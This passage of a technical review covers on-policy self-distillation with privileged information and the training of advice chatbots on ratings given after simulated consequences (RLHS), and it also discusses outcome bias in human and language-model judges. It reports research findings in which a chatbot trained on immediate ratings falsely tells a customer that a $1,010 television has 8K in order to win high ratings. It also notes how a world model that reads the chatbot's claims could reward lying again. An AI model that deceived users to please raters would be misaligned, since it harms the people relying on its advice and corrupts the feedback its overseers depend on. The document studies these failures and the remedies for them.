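Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe in such cases if the student can reconstruct it from what it has when deployed. They cite a driving system whose teacher saw an exact layout of the road while the student saw only camera images. The training worked because the student could recover the layout from the images. The faulty file meets this condition only if the bug report points to it.

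Two examples from SDPO differ in whether the student could have foreseen the feedback. In one, a program crashes because it divides by zero. The student could have foreseen this by checking the program, so the error message is suitable for training. In the other, a user asks for a function that returns "all numbers from 1 to n", the student includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher then lowers the probability of the tokens that include it. Nothing in the request suggested leaving n out, so a student that learned this correction would give the wrong answer to the next person who makes the same request.

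Comparisons of different kinds of help partly support the test. In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a larger teacher. According to Robert and Qader's summary, the student scored 63.0 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, when the teacher had no extra information. It scored 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher saw hints that described each step without carrying it out. A student can learn to think of such steps, but the answer alone contains no method.

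In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), Kara and Ersoy gave a self-teacher a critique of the student's attempt. The critique confirmed the correct steps and rewrote the mistaken step in the student's notation. According to the same review, giving the teacher this critique beat giving it a reference solution by 5.27 percentage points and beat GRPO by 16.11. The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions throughout the attempt, including where the student was already right, while the critique changed them mainly at the mistake. However, a separate 32-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques, so part of the gain may come from that model's ability.

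The test is less clear for the final answer to a math problem. The problem always determines the answer, so the student could in principle work it out. The test should therefore depend on whether this student can do so within its token limit, which a developer may not know before training. Robert and Qader rank a bare answer as the riskiest kind of help, but Kaur and colleagues found that it did less damage than a full solution. A bare answer may do less damage because it changes fewer of the teacher's predictions, which would also limit how much the student learns from it.

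### How well the test predicts results

Two studies from October 2026 provide new evidence for checking the test. In *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, Yu and Gorlla (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model on financial problems. When the model failed a problem, a frozen copy given the correct answer found the first mistaken step and wrote a short critique. Yu and Gorlla cut the attempt off just before the mistake. The copy then used the critique to score the model's next 100 tokens.

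In one problem, the student had to estimate the rent an apartment building would lose to vacant units. It took 5% of all income, including parking and laundry, instead of 5% of the rent. The critique was that, by convention, the percentage applies only to rent. A student that knows accounting could have recalled this, so the critique passes the test.

The critiques raised accuracy from 69.2% to 72.2%, but replacing every critique with the sentence "Your mistake is conceptual" gave 72.5%. That sentence contains no solution for the student to reconstruct, so the gain must come mostly from which tokens the scores applied to. The test doesn't cover the choice of tokens, only what information the teacher had.

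The result is tentative because each round used only about 25 problems, and the differences between the kinds of help were smaller than the variation between runs. For example, training with full reference solutions gave 70.4%, which isn't clearly worse. The vague sentence may work only when the model already knows the right convention. The coding agent couldn't have learned from it which file to open.

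Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared 16 forms of help on household, app-use and customer-service tasks. Full records of successful runs generally helped more than summaries, lists of strategies or checklists. For the instruction-following models, adding what the expert had observed to a record of its actions often helped further. These results are the opposite of what one would expect from Robert and Qader's ranking, which places hints and plans above worked solutions. The two findings are compatible if an agent can recover the expert's observations by looking for itself, which a model solving a math problem can't do, and if training doesn't discourage the agent from looking.

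The extra detail was less useful to a reasoning model. Its results on the household and app-use tasks fell when the expert's reasoning was included along with the expert's actions and observations. This fits Kaur and colleagues' finding that detailed help can disrupt a strategy that already works.

Zou and colleagues also looked for measurements that could predict, before training, which help would work. They tried three, and calculated how closely each one tracked the results of training for each of nine combinations of model and task.

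| Measurement | Correlation with results |
|---|---|
| How much more often the teacher succeeds with the help | −0.56 to 0.96 |
| How far the help shifts the teacher's probabilities | −0.84 to 0.95 |
| How much more the help lowers probabilities at mistakes than elsewhere | 0.10 to 0.94 |

The first measurement, the teacher's success rate, can be badly misleading, although it sounds the most natural. In the household tasks, the teacher could copy the last action from the expert's record without doing the work that led up to it. In customer service, it could read off an answer without making the required changes to the database. When the teacher did this, its success rate measured leakage of the answer rather than anything a student could learn.

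The third measurement was the only one with a positive correlation in all nine cases. A separate model first marks the mistaken steps in the student's failed attempts. The measurement is then

average over mistakes of (drop at the mistaken step − average drop at the same step across attempts)

where the drop is how much the help lowers the log-probability of the tokens the student wrote, with increases counted as zero. If the drop is 0.9 at mistakes and 0.3 at matching steps, the result is 0.6. Help that lowers all probabilities equally gets 0, however large the effect. The measure fits Yu and Gorlla's finding that location matters, but a correlation of 0.10 in the weakest case shows that it isn't a dependable guide to every model and task.

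In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had already used the first two kinds of measurement to study π-Distill, a method that simultaneously trains one model to act with privileged information and without it. They found that the method works best when the information makes the teacher much more successful without moving it far from the student. Keeping the teacher close to the student offers some protection against leakage, since a teacher that copies an answer will often behave differently from a student that can't see one. Zou and colleagues' results show why making the teacher more successful isn't enough.

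*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) also supports the reconstruction test. A teacher studied an agent's graded attempts and wrote the advice that would have helped. A separate small model, the adviser, then learned to write that advice from the task alone. General rules about common failures transferred well, while facts about a particular task helped only if the adviser could read them in the request. In WebShop, where the adviser could copy the requested size and color into its advice, the share of fully successful purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2%.

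### Remedies for each cause

If the damage comes from scores on words such as "wait", the simplest remedy is to weaken or skip those scores. Zhao and colleagues cap how much any one token in the vocabulary can contribute to the loss at each position. Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.02. The teacher gives its most likely token 0.70, and that token's contribution exceeds the cap. The capped contribution no longer affects the gradient, and the downward push on "wait" falls from 0.18 to 0.04. According to Kaur and colleagues, later versions of OPSD turn off the teacher's scores on deliberation tokens altogether. This protects those words, but it doesn't protect choices between lines of reasoning that aren't marked by such a word.

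A second group of remedies tries to remove the part of the signal that depends on unavailable information. Yu and colleagues give the same hint to a stronger teacher and to the student, and use the remaining difference to decide which tokens deserve strong training. Suppose a token's probability is 0.30 for the student alone, 0.85 for the student with the hint, and 0.90 for the teacher with the hint. The full score divides into two parts:

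log(0.90/0.30) = log(0.90/0.85) + log(0.85/0.30) ≈ 0.06 + 1.04

Only 0.06 reflects the teacher's greater ability, and the other 1.04 comes from the hint, so the method trains lightly on this token. The method beat ordinary distillation from the stronger model by an average of 7.5 points on eight language tests. It can't improve pure self-distillation, because a teacher and student that are the same model make identical predictions once both have the hint, and the part that reflects greater ability is always zero.

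Another approach, AR-OPD, needs no stronger model. As Robert and Qader describe it, one teacher is given the first half of a solution and another is given all of it. The target is the first teacher's prediction plus 60% of the difference between the two. If the first teacher assigns "wait" a probability of 0.15 and the second assigns it 0.02, the target is 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.13, or 0.072. The student's score for "wait" is then about −1.0, instead of the −2.3 it would be with the second teacher alone. The method reduced shortcuts based on the hidden solution by more than 20%. But the 60% is the same for every token, and in some problems the first half of the solution already reveals the key idea.

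π-Distill acts on the teacher instead of the target. It rewards the teacher for completing tasks but penalizes it for moving away from the student, so the teacher has a reason to prefer solutions the student might also find. Penaloza and colleagues trained it on records of a stronger model's actions without its reasoning. On travel-planning and customer-service tasks, it beat the usual sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning, even when the imitation stage had access to the reasoning.

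Loss of diversity needs a different remedy, because a teacher can narrow a student's methods even when every demonstration is correct and written by the student. A developer can draw equally many demonstrations from each method instead of drawing them in proportion to how often the student uses it. In the algebra and geometry example, the upward and downward shifts would then cancel, and the student would keep using algebra 75% of the time. Putting the teacher first in the divergence also helps, because the student then copies the average of the teacher's predictions and uses algebra 79% of the time instead of 90%. Nicolicioiu and colleagues improved diversity in their graph task by rewarding the model for taking different routes, but they did this with GRPO, not self-distillation.

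Developers can also bring the outcome back into the signal. Zou and colleagues combine the two kinds of credit:

credit = λ × GRPO credit + (1 − λ) × teacher's score

With λ = 0.9, a "wait" that the teacher scores at −2.3 receives 0.45 − 0.23 = 0.22 in a successful attempt with a GRPO credit of 0.5, so training still makes it more likely. In a failed attempt with a GRPO credit of −0.5, it receives −0.68. The best combinations beat GRPO alone on all three benchmarks. But the researchers tested them only on an instruction-following model, and reasoning models have the most deliberation to lose.

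## Feedback given after the consequences are known

Advice about what to buy or which treatment to choose often can't be checked against a known answer, so developers ask people to rate it. They usually collect the rating when the conversation ends, before anyone has acted on the advice. A rater who waits for the result can penalize false assurances, but the rating then also depends on luck.

### Advice that pleases at first

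*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem with a simulated shop. One customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the details of the three models. Options A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) had 8K. Option B cost $1,010, and its listing gave no resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it.

A customer's immediate rating depends on the consequences they expect, and a chatbot can improve those expectations by exaggerating. A customer who believes the exaggeration has good reason to give a high rating, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes exaggeration more likely. Liang and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

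Language models that rate advice can make the same mistake. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, a 2026 paper on systems that recommend a series of interventions, a language-model judge gave its highest rating to the system with the worst outcomes. That system wrote fluently and recommended too much. The result comes from one family of judges and one task, and the researchers defined the outcome score themselves.

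### Simulating what happens next

Real consequences can take months to appear, and some would harm the people involved, so reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) simulates consequences instead. For each training example, a simulated customer, played by a 70-billion-parameter language model, talks to chatbots from two stores that offer the same three products, then chooses a product or leaves without buying. A world model, which predicts what will happen next, then supplies the consequence, such as whether the television has 8K. The customer says which store gave better service only after learning the consequence.

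The two conversations form a preference pair, and the chatbot learns from these pairs with DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a separate reward model. The comparison method, ordinary RLHF, differs only in leaving out the consequence.

The world model must not rely on what the chatbot said. If the world model's prompt included the chatbot's claim that option B has 8K, it might predict that the television has 8K, and lying would earn a good rating again. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but not the predicted result of buying it.

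RLHS was tested on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, with 10,000 training pairs for each. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each option had a price and eight features.

### Happier customers and better purchases

The researchers also measured satisfaction, or how well each purchase served the customer, on a scale from −1 to 1. Leaving without buying scores 0, and a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. The score for a suitable product is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so option C scores 1 and option A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. The table shows averages for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot in the shopping task.

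| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, ratings after simulated consequences | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, ratings after simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, same, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings left customers almost perfectly satisfied, but the average customer was worse off than if they had bought nothing. The average score of −0.71 means that at least 71% bought a product without the feature they needed. Training on ratings given after simulated consequences raised the score to 0.18, which is modest but better than no advice. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

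Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots, both trained with DPO, on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged 3.74, and the one trained with RLHS averaged 3.69. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and all participants rated the service again. The first chatbot's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

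This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss bad advice. A developer with only the first set of ratings would have had no reason to choose the more honest chatbot. RLHS also helped outside shopping, raising average accuracy on a set of hallucination tests from 44% to 50%, while training on immediate ratings gave 43%.

Even with hindsight, customers can miss a chatbot's errors about products they didn't buy. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The RLHS chatbot said that only option A, at $950, had them, although option B had them too and cost $770. The customer bought A, which did have adjustable racks. A customer who learns only that would have no reason to lower the rating, unless the other store's chatbot had mentioned B. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they would have no reason to lower the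 rating of a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the rater all the information, but real customers rarely have that.

### What the theory covers

Liang and colleagues prove that longer hindsight brings feedback closer to an ideal. Suppose an evaluator sees N steps of consequences and chooses between two outcomes by the Bradley–Terry formula, where b measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better one. The probability of preferring the first outcome is then within the range

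σ( b × (R₁ − R₂ ± γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)) )

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two outcomes, γ is the discount for each step of delay, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the term after ± is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 with ten steps and 0.05 with fifty.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees accurate consequences and judges them by their true rewards. It also concerns the outcomes that occurred, not the decisions that led to them. The gamble from the first section wins 2 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 otherwise, an average loss of 2.8. With b = 1 and unlimited hindsight, an evaluator who saw one result of each choice would still prefer the gamble to a safe payoff of 0 in 53% of comparisons. An evaluator who compared average payoffs would prefer it in only 6%.

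This problem doesn't arise in the shopping task because a television either has 8K or doesn't. But advice about surgery or investments involves chance, and people find it hard to judge such advice without considering the result.

### How results change people's ratings

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man could have a heart operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Even with that risk, the operation raised his expected remaining life from 10 years to 13.8. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success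 raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

In another experiment, participants used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate a choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. They knew the odds and that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. They rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost. They also rated taking the $200 higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

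*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The difference was still 0.64 among the 44 people who said the outcome shouldn't count. The effect is clearly real in this scenario. But neither study included a group that wasn't told the result, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from harsh ratings after failure and how much from generous ratings after success.

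Knowing the result can also make it seem more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some participants also read that one of the outcomes had occurred, though this was usually false. This raised the probability they gave that outcome by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The average probability given to a British victory, for example, rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. The increase was still 9.2 points when people were told to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

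FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's study and two failed ones. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. If raters show the same effect, they may blame an adviser for failing to foresee something no one could have foreseen.

Raters need not always ignore results because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a result is useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Finding out that a television lacks 8K can show a rater that the chatbot made a claim its information didn't support. But if a patient dies from an operation with a known 8% risk of death, the rater learns nothing new about the decision to operate, since that risk was already part of it.

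### Language models as judges

RLHS used a language model to simulate the rater, so outcome bias in language models matters too. In a test of how realistic this simulation was, the model chose the same store as a majority of human participants in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but a model with a true agreement rate of 75% would match all ten about 6% of the time.

Some models seem prone to hindsight bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues in which hindsight changed language models' judgments of legal responsibility much more than people's. In Nakayashiki's own experiment with 11 models, a log showed that one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and another 50–70%. Each model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance and wrote a lesson for future runs. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the last result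 and the lesson, and chose a tool.

In the new sessions, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Most of the effect came from cases where the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent, so a model could reasonably infer a fault in the tool from a recent failure. But an effect of about 4 percentage points remained when the log included that statement. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect. The overall effect was clear in six models and small or absent in the other five.

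Asking the writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand lowered the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowing the writer to say nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. A developer could try similar wording with a judge, though Nakayashiki tested it only on lessons.

Judges that can check the evidence may still give too much weight to an earlier verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database. One had also received a false report from an "expert" that the work had failed, and it scored the work 0.70 instead of 0.99. This is confirmation bias rather than outcome bias, so a more direct test for RLHS would have a model rate the same advice, with known odds, after a success and after a failure.

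### Averaging over simulated outcomes

A simulator can try the same advice many times, which isn't possible in real life. Suppose some advice succeeds 80% of the time, and a rater gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A rater who sees only one outcome will give this good advice a 0 in one case out of five. The standard deviation of the rating is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40. Averaging ten independent outcomes reduces it to 0.40/√10, or about 0.13.

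Comparing pieces of advice on several outcomes each, rather than one, makes the comparisons more reliable. If the better advice succeeds 80% of the time and the alternative 60%, comparing one outcome of each produces a tie in 56% of comparisons, and the better advice wins 73% of the rest. With ten outcomes of each, 12% are ties, and the better advice wins 88% of the rest.

Averaging also makes outcome bias less harmful. If a rater gives s after a success and f after a failure, advice that succeeds with probability p has an average rating of

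p × s + (1 − p) × f

The average rating rises with p as long as s is greater than f, so rating failures lower helps show how often the advice works, even though it is unfair to a single unlucky decision. However, the gap between s and f also has to reflect how bad a failure is. Aiyer and colleagues found that a death lowered the physician's rating by 1.36 points on average, so an 8% risk of death would lower the average rating by only 0.11 points.

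The figure of 0.13 depends on the outcomes being independent. If all ten simulations of an investment share an assumption about interest rates, they tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes, the standard deviation of the average is 0.24, and adding more simulations cannot bring it below 0.22.

More simulations also can't correct a simulator that is wrong. Suppose a risky treatment works 60% of the time in reality but 85% of the time in the simulator. With enough simulations, the treatment will almost always rank above advice that really works 80% of the time, so averaging makes the wrong ranking more certain.

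This could happen because the world model was given the chatbot's confident claims, and RLHS can prevent that by hiding the conversation. But the world model may also have overrated the treatment from the start. The chatbot can't change that error, as Liang and colleagues point out, but training will still teach it to recommend whatever the world model overrates. If the chatbot's own model also serves as the world model, it is likely to make the same mistakes in both roles. Utility in the shopping task fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 with this setup, but predicting whether a product has a feature is much easier than predicting the effects of a treatment. A developer would need to check the world model's predictions against real results.

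### When the labels already include the outcome

Sometimes raters have already seen the outcome, and the developer has only their labels. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) considers robots that learn from such labels. People watch pairs of short clips and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward function to a few hundred of these choices, uses it to score a much larger set of unlabeled runs, and trains a policy on the scores.

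The usual method assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards for its steps, where each reward r(s, a) depends only on the state and the action. Gao and colleagues object that people judge actions partly by what followed. If someone prefers a clip in which a person buys a lottery ticket and wins, the usual method gives some of the credit to buying the ticket.

Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL) instead lets the reward for each step depend on the next k steps:

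score of a clip = sum over its steps of r(s, a | next k steps)

It fits these rewards to the labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. Before training the policy, it averages over the possible futures:

r(s, a) = average of r(s, a | z), with z drawn from P(z | s, a)

Here z is a compressed description of the next k steps. A separate network learns, from the unlabeled runs, which futures tend to follow each action. The researchers normally set k to five and averaged over 20 sampled futures.

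The HPL paper tested the idea on a gamble that wins 10% of the time, against a safe option that pays 0. The labeled data contained four pairs of clips, in which three of the five gambles won. Suppose the reward for gambling is 1 when a win follows and −1 when a loss follows. At the win rate in the labeled clips, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which makes gambling look better than playing safe. At the true win rate, which HPL can learn from the unlabeled runs, the average is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

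Gao and colleagues repeated the test 500 times. The usual method gave gambling the higher reward in almost half the trials, while HPL consistently favored the safe option. Both methods predicted every preference label correctly, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the difference.

HPL also beat the usual method on seven of eight simulated robot tasks with labels from real people. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, it raised the score for rotating a pen with a robotic hand from 14.1 to 70.9 when the unlabeled runs came from human demonstrations. It scored lower on one walking task, at 64.1 against 69.5. Implementation details matter a great deal here, as the usual method scored 64.3 on a hopping task in the researchers' version but 11.6 in an earlier paper. The simulations also involve little chance, so the gamble is the more direct test of whether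 HPL corrects for luck.

HPL corrects for how often each future occurs, but like the labels in the first section, its preference labels don't measure how much better one future is than another. The futures in the unlabeled runs also depend on what the old policy did next. If the old policy usually dropped the pen after a good grip, HPL would give the grip a low reward, even though a better policy would have held on.
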